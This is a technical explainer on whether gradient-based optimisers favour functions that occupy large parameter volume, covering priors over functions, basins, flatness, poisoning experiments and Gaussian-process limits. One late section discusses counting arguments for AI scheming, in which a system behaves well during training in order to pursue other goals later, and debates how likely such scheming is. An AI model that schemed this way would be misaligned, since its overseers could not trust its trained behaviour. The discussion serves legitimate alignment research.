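# Does the optimiser favour functions with large parameter volume? Architecture, training dynamics and the loss landscape

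## The question and the terms needed to state it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of the parameters are weights, which set how strongly the output of one unit feeds into the next. The architecture is the number of layers, their widths and the pattern of connections between units. Within one architecture, each setting of the parameters produces one function from inputs to outputs, for instance from the pixels of a photograph to the label "frog" or "truck". Training is the search for a setting that does a task well. Researchers disagree about how much the search procedure shapes the resulting function and how much the architecture determines it before training begins.

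The search needs a score. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones on a training set, a collection of inputs with known labels. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step a program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

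where θ stands for the whole list of parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples at a time, which is cheaper and makes the path noisy. Adam, a widely used variant, also rescales the step separately for each parameter. "Optimiser" is the general word for all such procedures.

Large networks can often reach zero errors on the training set, and a network that does so is called an interpolating network. Zero training errors do not guarantee accuracy on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. One network with about 1.6 million parameters fitted both versions perfectly.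 Its accuracy on new photographs was 86% after training on the true labels and 10% after training on the random ones, which is the rate expected from guessing. Neither run used weight decay or data augmentation, two common aids to generalisation.

They also randomised only some of the labels, and the networks again fitted every label. Such a network classifies every correctly labelled photograph in the training set correctly and nearly all the others incorrectly. So some parameter settings fit a clean set of examples perfectly and still misclassify many other photographs. In the learning-theory terms used by Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, many classifiers tie for the lowest training error but disagree on unseen inputs, and the learning algorithm has to break the tie. In linear regression with more features than examples, gradient descent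 started at zero is known to break it by converging to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, but there is no agreed equivalent for deep networks.

### From parameter settings to functions

One candidate for the tie-breaker is sheer number. Some functions may come out of far more parameter settings than others, in which case almost any search would tend to run into them. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, made this idea precise. The parameter-function map, M, is the rule that takes a parameter setting θ to the function M(θ) that the network then computes. Draw the parameters at random from some distribution p(θ), typically a Gaussian, and the map turns that distribution into a prior over functions:

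P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

The bracket equals 1 when the setting θ computes f and 0 otherwise, so P(f) is the share of parameter space, under p, that belongs to f. (Other authors mean other things by a function's "volume", such as the size of the flat region around one trained network.)

To see how uneven P(f) is, Valle Pérez and colleagues took a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, roughly 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them. In samples of up to ten billion random parameter settings, some functions appeared repeatedly, which would not happen if all functions were equally likely. When the functions were sorted by frequency, the one at rank r had a probability close to 1/(r ln N), where N is the number of possible functions. By this formula,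 the most common function has a probability of a little over 1%, and the rarest is 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Ten billion samples can confirm only about the first ten of those orders, and the rest are extrapolated from the formula.

The frequent functions were also simple, in the sense that a compression method could describe their table of outputs briefly. Valle Pérez and colleagues explained this with an upper bound from algorithmic information theory,

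P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the network and not on f. The bound runs in one direction only. A frequent function has to be simple, but a simple function can still be rare. Nor does the bound prove that a given map is uneven to begin with, as they acknowledged; the sampling had to show that.

Inferring good performance on new data from simplicity requires a further assumption, that real tasks mostly have simple target functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to this whole family of arguments because they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual function to its accuracy on unseen inputs. In their view, the arguments rely on the word "simple" where they need a proof. The objection is fair, but it applies less to a second argument in the 2018 work, which needs only the prior probabilities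 and some data to combine them with.

### The two distributions to compare

Let S be a training set. Throw away every random network that makes an error on S. What remains is the Bayesian posterior:

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 if it does not

Here P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all functions that fit S. The probability of each of these functions is multiplied by the same factor, so if one was a thousand times more likely than another before the data arrived, it still is. A direct but hopelessly slow way to sample from this distribution is to draw random parameters until a network fits the training set.

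Valle Pérez and colleagues used P(S) to bound the error of such a network. With m training examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of those examples, the expected error ε on new data satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

The upper bound on the error is lower when more prior probability lies on functions that fit the data. For a convolutional network and 10,000 training images, the bound was 13.4% on a two-class version of the MNIST handwritten digits, where the measured error was 2.3%, and 48.5% on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, where the measured error was 32.0%. These bounds are loose, but classical bounds based on network size give no guarantee at all here.

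The guarantee covers networks drawn from the posterior, but networks aren't trained that way in practice. To apply it to real training, Valle Pérez and colleagues made what they called an informal assumption: "Stochastic gradient descent samples the zero-error region close to uniformly." They offered some early evidence from the seven-input network and wrote that much more work was needed. The later dispute is largely about this assumption.

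Stating it exactly takes one more distribution. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, defined the optimiser probability as

P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ_end) = f] P_OPT(θ_end|θ_start, S) p(θ_start) dθ_start dθ_end

P_OPT(f|S) is the fraction of training runs on S, each from a random starting point, that end at the function f. It measures the size of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which this optimiser ends at f. The definition needs a stopping rule. Mingard and colleagues normally stopped each run after the first pass through the data with no training errors, but in some experiments, which they labelled "overtraining", they continued for a fixed number of further passes.

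The question is whether P_OPT(f|S) is close to P_B(f|S). Any systematic difference between them is an optimiser bias. Both are probabilities of functions rather than parameters, so they can match even if the trained weights look nothing like randomly drawn ones.

### An example with two weights

A single threshold unit is small enough that we can work out both distributions by hand. It has two inputs and two weights, and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights are independent standard Gaussians, and we write each function as its outputs on the inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), in that order. The first output depends on the sign of w₁, the second on the sign of w₂ and the third on the sign of w₁ + w₂.

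The two weights are independent standard Gaussians, so the vector (w₁, w₂) is equally likely to point in any direction, and the prior of a function is the fraction of the circle of directions that produces it. If both weights are positive, so is their sum, which gives 111 a prior of 1/4. If both are negative, the function is 000, which also has prior 1/4. If w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, the outputs begin 10, and the line w₁ + w₂ = 0 cuts this quarter of the circle in half, giving 101 where |w₁| > |w₂| and 100 where |w₁| < |w₂|. The opposite quarter splits in the same way into 011 and 010. Each of these four functions has prior 1/8. The remaining two patterns, 110 and 001, are impossible.

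*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem that confirms the count. For a unit of this kind with n binary inputs and a weight distribution that is symmetric under sign flips, the number of inputs that produce a 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1. With n = 2, the possible totals are 0, 1, 2 and 3, each with probability 1/4. The functions 000 and 111 therefore each have probability 1/4, while 100 and 010 have a combined probability of 1/4, as do 101 and 011.

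The training set in this case is a single example, the input (1,0) with label 1. A weight setting fits it if and only if w₁ is positive, which has probability 1/2. Dividing the priors of the three functions that fit the example by 1/2 gives posterior probabilities of 1/2 for 111, 1/4 for 101 and 1/4 for 100.

Gradient descent cannot work on the threshold, whose output is flat almost everywhere, so it uses a smooth loss on the weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The usual choice for an example with label 1 is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)). Its gradient is a multiple of the input, which here is (1,0), so training increases w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged.

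Suppose the steps are very small and training stops as soon as the function fits the training data. Half of the runs start with w₁ positive, so they already fit and stop immediately. They contribute 1/4 to 111, 1/8 to 101 and 1/8 to 100. The other half start with w₁ negative and stop when it has barely crossed zero, where w₁ is so small that w₂ alone decides the output on (1,1). These runs produce 111 if w₂ is positive and 100 if it is negative, which adds 1/4 to each. The totals are 1/2 for 111, 1/8 for 101 and 3/8 for 100.

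If training instead continues after the first fit, the logistic loss keeps falling as w₁ grows, but never reaches zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that in problems like this one the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of training time and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution. This solution is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a weighted sum of at least 1 on the correct side. With one example at (1,0), that vector is (1,0). Eventually w₁ exceeds the size of any negative w₂, the output on (1,1) flips to 1, and 100 becomes 101. The final probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

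| Outputs on (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Random weights | Random weights that fit | Small steps, stop at first fit | Small steps, train on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 000 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The function 111 keeps its posterior probability throughout, because it depends on the sign of w₂ and training on the example does not change w₂. Only the probabilities of 101 and 100 change. These two functions have equal priors and equal posteriors, so random guessing finds them equally often. Training with small steps and stopping early produces 100 three times as often as 101, while long training eliminates 100.

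The step size matters too. If training still stops at the first fit but the steps are enormous, a negative w₁ jumps past zero in one step to a value larger than the size of any likely w₂. The shares of 101 and 100 then swap, becoming 3/8 and 1/8 respectively.

The example also shows that measured agreement with the Bayesian posterior can be an accident of timing. As training continues in small steps past the first fit, the share of 100 falls continuously from 3/8 to 0, so at some point it equals 1/4. Stopping every run at that point would give a perfect match with the posterior. The example is too small to show whether shifts of this size matter in a large network, because its prior probabilities differ by a factor of two at most, while those in the seven-input network appear to differ by dozens of orders of magnitude.

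### What turns on the answer

If the two distributions nearly coincide, a researcher can use random untrained networks to predict which functions an architecture will favour when trained, and the choice of optimiser mainly affects training speed. Some theory supports this possibility. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that parameters drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit the data generalise well, given enough data, when a much smaller network can explain that data. In other work the answer depends on the network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a neural network, and proves that randomly drawn solutions that fit the data generalise when the network is deep relative to its width, but fail to when it is wide relative to its depth.

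If the distributions differ in ways that matter, then changing the optimiser changes what is learned, and a study of untrained networks will give an incomplete account. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue for this view and want researchers to design optimisers for the kind of solution they lead to. In one illustration, a small network learned three scrambled versions of the MNIST digits in turn. When trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes interactions between weights into account, it lost less of its performance on the earlier tasks than with SGD or a version of Adam, and its internal representation occupied fewer dimensions, although all three runs started from the same point. The paper presents such cases as closer to thought experiments than to systematic tests.

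*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on how much the random initial weights still affect a network after training. The team trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 many times, varying only the scale of those weights. Under SGD with a low learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, while training accuracy stayed above 99.5% at every scale. Under Adam, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, test accuracy varied by only 4.3 points across scales. A well-tuned SGD recipe with a higher learning rate and weight decay eliminated this variation and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

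The threshold unit suggests how this can happen. Multiplying both of its weights by ten changes no output, so the prior stays the same. But a negative w₂ becomes ten times larger in magnitude, and w₁, which grows only logarithmically, then takes exponentially longer to overtake it. In a deep network, changing the initial scale may also alter the prior, so the experiment does not isolate the optimiser's contribution, but it does show that architecture and data alone do not determine the result.

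A test of whether P_OPT matches P_B has to compare the functions themselves, because two procedures can be equally accurate but make their mistakes on different inputs. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes optimisers that reach statistically indistinguishable test losses on financial time-series forecasting but select different functions.

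## What counts as the volume of a function

Defining the prior P(f) requires only a distribution over parameters and a list of inputs on which to compare functions. For a large trained network, direct sampling cannot estimate it, because no feasible number of random draws would land on the function in question. Researchers have therefore measured other quantities near the trained parameters, such as the extent of the surrounding low-loss region or the curvature of the loss, and several of these are also called volume. These quantities can differ by enormous factors, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

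### One function, five measurements

A network with one hidden unit and two weights is enough to separate them. The unit is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's output is

f(x) = w₂ · max(w₁x, 0)

Suppose we train it on a single example, the input 1 with target output 1, using squared error as the loss. When w₁ is positive, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit the example and compute the same function on every input.

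The function's prior, P(f), is the total probability of the weight settings that produce it. This network outputs a real number, and the settings with w₁w₂ exactly equal to 1 form a curve with probability zero, so we count any setting whose output on the training input is within 0.2 of the target, which means a loss below 0.04. A classifier compared on a finite list of inputs would not need this tolerance. If the weights are independent standard Gaussians, about 2.7% of random draws qualify. This percentage depends on the width of the Gaussian but not on the optimiser.

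Under a uniform measure over the whole plane, the same set has infinite area, because the strip of good settings gets thinner along each axis too slowly for the total to converge. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved the general version for ReLU networks. Multiplying all the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number α, and all the weights out of it by 1/α, leaves the function unchanged. If the two layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, this rescaling multiplies the volume of a small box of low-loss settings around a minimum by α^(n₁−n₂), which can be arbitrarily large when the layers differ in size. When they are the same size, repeated rescaling produces infinitely many non-overlapping boxes of equal volume. In both cases, the connected low-loss region around any minimum in which neither layer is all zeros has infinite volume, so its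 volume cannot be used to rank one such minimum above another.

Local volume is finite in this example because it includes only the points that a straight line from the trained setting can reach before the loss crosses a cutoff. For a cutoff of 0.04, the area around (1, 1) is about 0.68. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, derived the formula for this area and found that rescaling the two weights does not change it, so the area around (10, 0.1) is also about 0.68. That depends on each layer having one weight. If the layers are of unequal size, rescaling again multiplies the volume by α^(n₁−n₂), and two settings of the same function have different local volumes. The two regions in the example also differ in size if we measure them by Gaussian probability. The region around (1, 1) then holds about 2.6% of random draws and the one around (10, 0.1) less than 0.01%,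 because w₁ is above 3 everywhere in the second region.

Flatness describes the curvature of the loss exactly at the minimum. Researchers usually measure it with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues give the curvature along its principal directions. This measure needs no cutoff or distribution, but it depends on the coordinates. The largest eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) and 200 at (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues proved that, for any chosen number, a minimum of a ReLU network with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest eigenvalue exceeds that number. They added that a change of coordinates can make almost any minimum look flat or sharp. Their proof shows that badly scaled settings exist, but training may never reach them. They did not deny that, among the minima standard training reaches, the flatter ones tend to generalise better.

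The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within c of the minimum. As c shrinks to zero,

V(c) ~ c^λ

and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. If the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, λ is half the number of parameters, which would be 1 here. The two-weight network has one direction in which the loss stays at zero, and its λ is 1/2 at both settings. The exponent measures how fast the volume shrinks and leaves out how large it was to start with. Compare two one-parameter losses, θ² with λ = 1/2 and 10,000θ⁴ with λ = 1/4. At a cutoff of one in a million, the low-loss interval of the second is about three times as wide as that of the first. At a cutoff of 0.01, it is less than a third as wide. A lower λ therefore guarantees a larger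 volume only at small enough cutoffs.

A basin of attraction depends on the optimiser. With very small gradient steps from Gaussian starting weights, the two-weight network reaches zero loss whenever w₁ and w₁ + w₂ both start positive, which covers 3/8 of all starting points. From the others, w₁ is or becomes negative, so the unit outputs zero and the gradient vanishes. The basin is about fourteen times the size of the low-loss region it leads to. In general, a small low-loss region can have a large basin, and measurements inside the region would give no information about the basin. The threshold unit also had functions with equal priors but basins of different sizes.

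| Quantity | What it depends on | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total measure | Distribution over weights, tolerance | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Local volume, uniform | Cutoff, coordinates | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Local volume, Gaussian | Cutoff, distribution over weights | 2.6% | under 0.01% |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Coordinates | 4 | 200 |
| Learning coefficient | Loss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Basin of attraction | Optimiser, distribution of starting weights | 37.5% | 37.5% |

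### Copies and many small regions

The local volume around one trained network can be much smaller than the function's total volume, because the same function usually occurs in many parts of parameter space. The simplest reason is permutation. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the parameters but not the function. In the seven-input network of Valle Pérez and colleagues, each of the two 40-unit layers has 40! orderings if all its units differ, so every such solution has about 7 × 10^95 copies. This factor is the same for any two solutions whose units all differ, so it mostly cancels when we compare their volumes.

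The number of solutions that are not copies of each other does not cancel when two functions' volumes are compared. One function might occupy a single region with a share of 10^−100 of parameter space, while another occupies 10^30 separate regions with a share of 10^−120 each. Each of the second function's regions is 10^20 times smaller, but their total share is 10^−90, ten billion times that of the first function.

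Volumes add in the same way for classes of functions. If the rank formula for the seven-input network, 1/(r ln N), holds at every rank, the thousand most common functions fill about 8% of parameter space, though they are only about 3 in 10^36 of the possible functions. Under the same formula, functions ranked below the ten-billionth, each with a prior of about one in a trillion or less, together fill nearly three quarters. A strongly uneven prior can therefore still put most of its weight on functions that are individually very rare, and the training data then have to exclude most of them.

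### Measuring the region around a trained network

Comparing the regions around good and bad solutions requires some bad ones, which ordinary training seldom produces. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) produced them by poisoning the loss with a term that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of labelled examples, drawn from the same source as the training data. A large enough network can fit the training set and still get these other examples wrong, so it performs badly on new data. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one started from the same initial weights and both reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracies were 97.1% and 28.2% respectively.

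Such solutions are easy to find deliberately. On a toy task with points along two spirals, the team started the poisoned training from many stages of an ordinary SGD run. Each time, it reached a nearby solution that fitted the training data but had test accuracy close to chance. The ordinary run bypassed all of these solutions and ended at 98.5% test accuracy.

Huang and colleagues explained this by volume. They defined a basin as the points near a minimum with a loss below 0.1, which makes it a low-loss region and not a basin of attraction. To estimate its volume in n dimensions, they picked a random direction u, moved along it until the loss crossed the cutoff, recorded the distance r(u), and repeated this for 3,000 directions. The volume is

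V = ω_n · average of r(u)^n

where ω_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. For SVHN the regions around good minima were larger by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. The power n makes such a figure less strange than it looks. In a network with 269,722 parameters, the size of one of their image classifiers, a radius longer by 10% in every direction multiplies the volume by more than 10^11,000.

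They also built a task on which a bias towards large volume should make training miss the natural solution. Points of two colours lay in rings that a circle could separate. When the rings were far apart, SGD found the circle. When the gap was so narrow that a tiny change in the weights would make the circle misclassify points, SGD instead found contorted boundaries that kept a wide margin from most points and picked out the rest individually. This is better evidence that small regions are hard to find than the poisoned networks are, because here the small region contained the natural solution. But the experiment doesn't show whether the region's small volume or some other property of narrow-margin solutions makes them hard for gradient descent to reach.

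Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, showed that the radial method nearly always underestimates the volume. The average of r(u)^n is correct in expectation, but almost all of it comes from a few directions that are too rare to sample in practice. Consider an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions whose half-width is 1 along 500 axes and 100 along the other 500. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean of the half-widths, which is 10. But a line drawn from the centre in a random direction typically leaves the ellipsoid at a distance of about 1.4, because it runs partly along the narrow axes. The typical estimate is therefore too small by a factor of (10/1.4)^1000, or about 850 orders of magnitude, and taking a few thousand more samples barely reduces the error.

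The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so the larger of two estimates is almost certainly the better one. Scherlis and Belrose used this to test improvements to the method. They stretched the random directions towards the flatter axes and divided by a correction factor to keep the expected value right. The Adam optimiser keeps a running average of squared gradients for each parameter, which indicates which axes are flat, and stretching by this average raised the estimates substantially. On a small network, stretching by the full Hessian hardly improved on the naive method. Scherlis and Belrose could not explain this, since it should have worked at least as well.

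They changed what the method measures as well. Instead of the loss they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the altered network's output probabilities are from the trained network's. This keeps the region close to a single behaviour. And they replaced the uniform measure by the Gaussian from which training draws its initial weights, so that the result is a probability. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimated that a random draw lands in the region around the trained model, within an average divergence of 0.01 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), with a probability of about

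1 / 10^(3.6 × 10^8)

or one in a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. That is a factor of between 10^11 and 10^12 for each parameter. The figure depends heavily on the cutoff: the measured volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, so a tenfold looser cutoff would add some 15 million orders of magnitude. Permuted copies matter much less. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10^2,568 orderings, and even a hundred such layers would contribute fewer than 300,000 orders.

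The power n/2 is also what λ would be if the Hessian had no zero eigenvalues, but studies of the learning coefficient find much lower values. Scherlis and Belrose attribute the difference to their use of KL divergence or to the Gaussian, which limits how much the flat directions can contribute. So although the two methods have a common motivation, theirs implies that this kind of network has almost no flat directions, while the learning coefficient implies that it has a great many.

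With the improved estimator they repeated the poisoning experiment on a 3.4-million-parameter image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. At the end of training the poisoned network had a smaller local volume than the ordinary one, even when they measured it on clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. Local volume tends to fall as a network learns, and for much of the run the poisoned network had learned less and had the larger volume. Its volume dropped below the ordinary network's at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on held-out data also diverged from the ordinary network's. A large local volume can therefore mean that a network has found a simple rule or that it has not learned much yet, so comparisons are informative only between networks that fit the training data about equally well.

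### Versions of the volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is, loosely, that networks generalise because good solutions fill most of the volume that fits the data. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several precise versions. In the strong version, training samples from a Bayesian posterior over parameters, so the probability density of ending at a setting θ is proportional to ρ(θ)e^(−L(θ)), where ρ is the initial distribution and L is the loss. Two settings with the same initial density and the same loss would then be equally likely. Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false for real networks, and they calculate that SGD violates it even inside a single bowl-shaped basin.

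The strong version requires more than equality between P_OPT(f|S) and P_B(f|S). An optimiser could reach each function with the right frequency but still fail as a sampler of parameters, because it favours one part of every region. The basin version allows this, since it requires only that the probability of ending in a low-loss region be proportional to the region's total share of the initial distribution, wherever in the region training stops.

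A weaker claim compares two regions A and B that both have low training loss but differ in, say, test accuracy. The ratio of their probabilities after training splits exactly into two terms:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ₀(A)/μ₀(B)] + log [d(A)/d(B)]

Here μ₀(A) is the share of the initial distribution that lies in A, and d(A) is the average factor by which training has raised the probability density there. The first term is the volume ratio, and the second is the optimiser's contribution, which is zero before training. The hypothesis is that the second term is still smaller than the first at the end of training. For example, if A has 10^100 times the volume of B and the optimiser multiplies the odds of B over A by 10^60, A is still 10^40 times as likely as B.

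Because this version permits large optimiser biases, it is more plausible but also harder to test. The poisoning experiments estimate only the volume term, and only for one region at a time. Scherlis and Belrose suggest obtaining the density term by tracing a region back through training to the initial weights that lead to it, which would mean measuring a basin of attraction. They had not done this, and they say their results are consistent with the general picture but cannot confirm any particular version.

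Huang and colleagues offered less direct evidence that the optimiser matters little. They trained one type of image classifier with eleven gradient methods and two other methods, and the resulting networks all generalised far better than a linear model with a similar number of parameters. This rules out an explanation specific to SGD. But all thirteen methods improve a network step by step from a starting point, so they could share a bias.

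### More data and smaller volumes

People often combine the volume hypothesis with the claim that solutions in large regions generalise better than solutions in small ones. Fan and colleagues tested this by training networks on different amounts of correct data from the same dataset, then measuring each network's local volume on the loss of a small subset that all of them fitted. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits reached 97.7% test accuracy, and one trained on 60 digits reached 67.5%. On the loss defined by those 60 digits, the less accurate network had a much larger volume. Random changes to its weights also went further before the loss crossed the cutoff, whether measured by the shortest, average or longest distance.

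The same thing happened with CIFAR-10, SVHN and a set of clothing images. In each case, training on a given amount of data found a larger region than training on more data did. This fits the idea that training tends to find large regions, but contradicts the idea that the largest region generalises best. The solution that generalises better also existed when there was little data, but its region was too small for training to find.

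Adding data changed the order because it shrank the regions at different rates. Once the loss included examples that a network had not learned, its region collapsed, while the region of the network trained on those examples survived. Among the networks found at each data size, the longest sampled radius fell as a power of the number of examples. The exponent was about −0.18 for the MNIST network, so a tenfold increase in data cut the radius by about a third. For a network with about 235,000 parameters, this lowers the estimated volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude. Lowering the loss cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the exponent to −0.26.

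P(f) does not depend on the data, so none of this happens to it. The low-loss region around a network shrinks because it also contains parameter settings that compute other functions, and the new example rules some of those out. In terms of the prior, the MNIST result suggests that many functions with more total volume than the accurate ones also fit 60 digits, and that more digits eliminate them. This is only a suggestion, because the experiment did not measure total volumes.

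With the amount of data held fixed, larger volume usually went with higher test accuracy. Smaller training batches increased both, as did sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that lowers the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. Adding wrongly labelled examples shrank the regions more than adding the same number of correct ones, so most small regions probably belong to bad solutions. But Fan and colleagues found an exception in which the data never changed. They trained a small network on arithmetic modulo 97, a task known for grokking, in which test accuracy stays low long after the network fits its training data and then rises sharply. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly moved and test accuracy rose dramatically, while the local volume shrank steadily.

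The arithmetic and spiral tasks also produced cases that fit the volume hypothesis less well. Training on enough data sometimes led to a smaller region than training on more data did. Fan and colleagues reply that there may be very many such small regions, with a large total volume. The example with 10^30 regions shows that this is possible, but they had no count of the regions. Without a count, their reply could fit almost any measurement of a single region.

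The researchers stretched each random direction in proportion to the size of the weights in each layer, so that a rescaled copy of a network would get the same volume as the original. A further limitation is that this makes the unit of length differ between networks, so the result is no longer a share of parameter space under one fixed distribution. The main trends survived without this step. Together with the grokking result, these trends make local volume a poor general measure of how well a solution generalises, though it may still help to predict which solution training will find.

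### Counting functions and weighing them

Comparing volumes also differs from counting functions, and the difference matters for an argument about AI systems. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises a common reason to expect scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. In the version that the safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out in a report, a very wide range of goals would motivate a system to scheme, while only a narrow range would make it behave well sincerely. On this reasoning, there are "more" schemers that earn high reward, so we should expect training to produce one.

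Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that reaches a false conclusion. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. Fixing the answers to 992 training problems still leaves about 10^430,096,561. Nearly all of these give wrong answers to most of the other problems, so by the same reasoning a trained network should fail on new sums. In practice, such networks do generalise. One cannot object that networks are unable to represent the bad functions, because the poisoned networks of Huang and colleagues show that they can represent functions of that kind.

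Giving every function the same probability is a mistake. Three functions fit the threshold unit's example, so a count would give each a probability of 1/3, but random weights that fit the example produce one of the three half the time. Larger networks can be far more uneven. Belrose and Pope go further and reject the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probabilities when nothing favours any of them, because the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes.

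Defenders of the original reasoning mostly accepted that a count of functions fails, and denied that they had made one. Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth argued for a corrected version in the comments on the essay by Belrose and Pope. Another commenter there pointed out that simpler functions correspond to more parameter settings, so a count of settings doesn't predict overfitting. A comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a related essay, also states that Hubinger and others who use counting arguments do not endorse the version that counts functions. One sceptic asked what work the counting still does once the functions have unequal weights. The answer was that one multiplies the number of cases by their relative probability:

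P(class) = number of functions in the class × their average prior

The total volume of the bad labellings depends on how many there are as well as on the volume of each, which limits what the poisoning experiments can establish. The SVHN test set has 26,032 images in ten classes, so there are 10^26,032 ways to label it, and almost all of them are wrong on about 90% of the images. If each bad labelling had 10,000 orders of magnitude less volume than the good one, the bad labellings would still have far more volume in total. The 10,000 is a lower bound, and the real difference may well be large enough for the good labelling to outweigh all the bad ones combined. An experiment can test this by sampling from all the networks that fit the data, but not by comparing one good network with one bad one.

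For scheming, neither factor is known. The addition example defeats the argument from the number of functions, but it leaves open how much parameter volume schemers would occupy. It therefore cannot by itself support the probability of 0.1% or less that Belrose and Pope suggest for scheming arising spontaneously. They base that figure partly on other claims about what training favours, such as a preference for functions whose outputs change slowly with their inputs. The dispute was still going in May 2026, when *Counting arguments in AI safety* gave the general form of the reasoning, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. For overfitting, the unevenness of P(f) is such a reason. Nobody has measured whether this unevenness favours or disfavours schemers.

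## Measuring how often training finds each function

To compare P_OPT(f|S) with P_B(f|S), researchers need both probabilities for the same functions. These are hard to estimate for an image classifier because there are too many functions for any one to turn up twice, and random parameters almost never fit the training set. Mingard and colleagues made the comparison feasible by using a coarser definition of a function and replacing random draws of parameters with a formula.

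They fixed a training set and a small test set, usually of 100 images, and used tasks with only two labels, such as telling even MNIST digits from odd ones. They kept only networks that fitted the training set perfectly, so any two could differ only in their answers on other images. They therefore defined a function as the list of a network's answers on the test set. With 100 test images, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions.

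To estimate P_OPT, the team trained between 10,000 and a million networks, depending on the experiment, recorded each network's 100 answers, and discarded runs that never reached zero errors.

### A random network of infinite width

For P_B they used the limit of an infinitely wide network. A network's output is the sum of the unit values in the last hidden layer, each multiplied by a random weight. As the layer gets wider, the sum has more and smaller terms, and its distribution approaches a Gaussian, as the total of many dice does. The outputs on several inputs become jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process, and its mean and covariance describe it completely. Here the mean is zero, and the architecture determines the covariance, which measures how strongly the outputs on two inputs vary together.

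Conditioning a Gaussian process on data takes only linear algebra. Code the training labels as −1 and +1 in a list y. Let K contain the covariances among the training inputs, k the covariances between the training inputs and one test input, and v the variance of the output on that test input. Given the training labels, the test output is Gaussian with

mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = v − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

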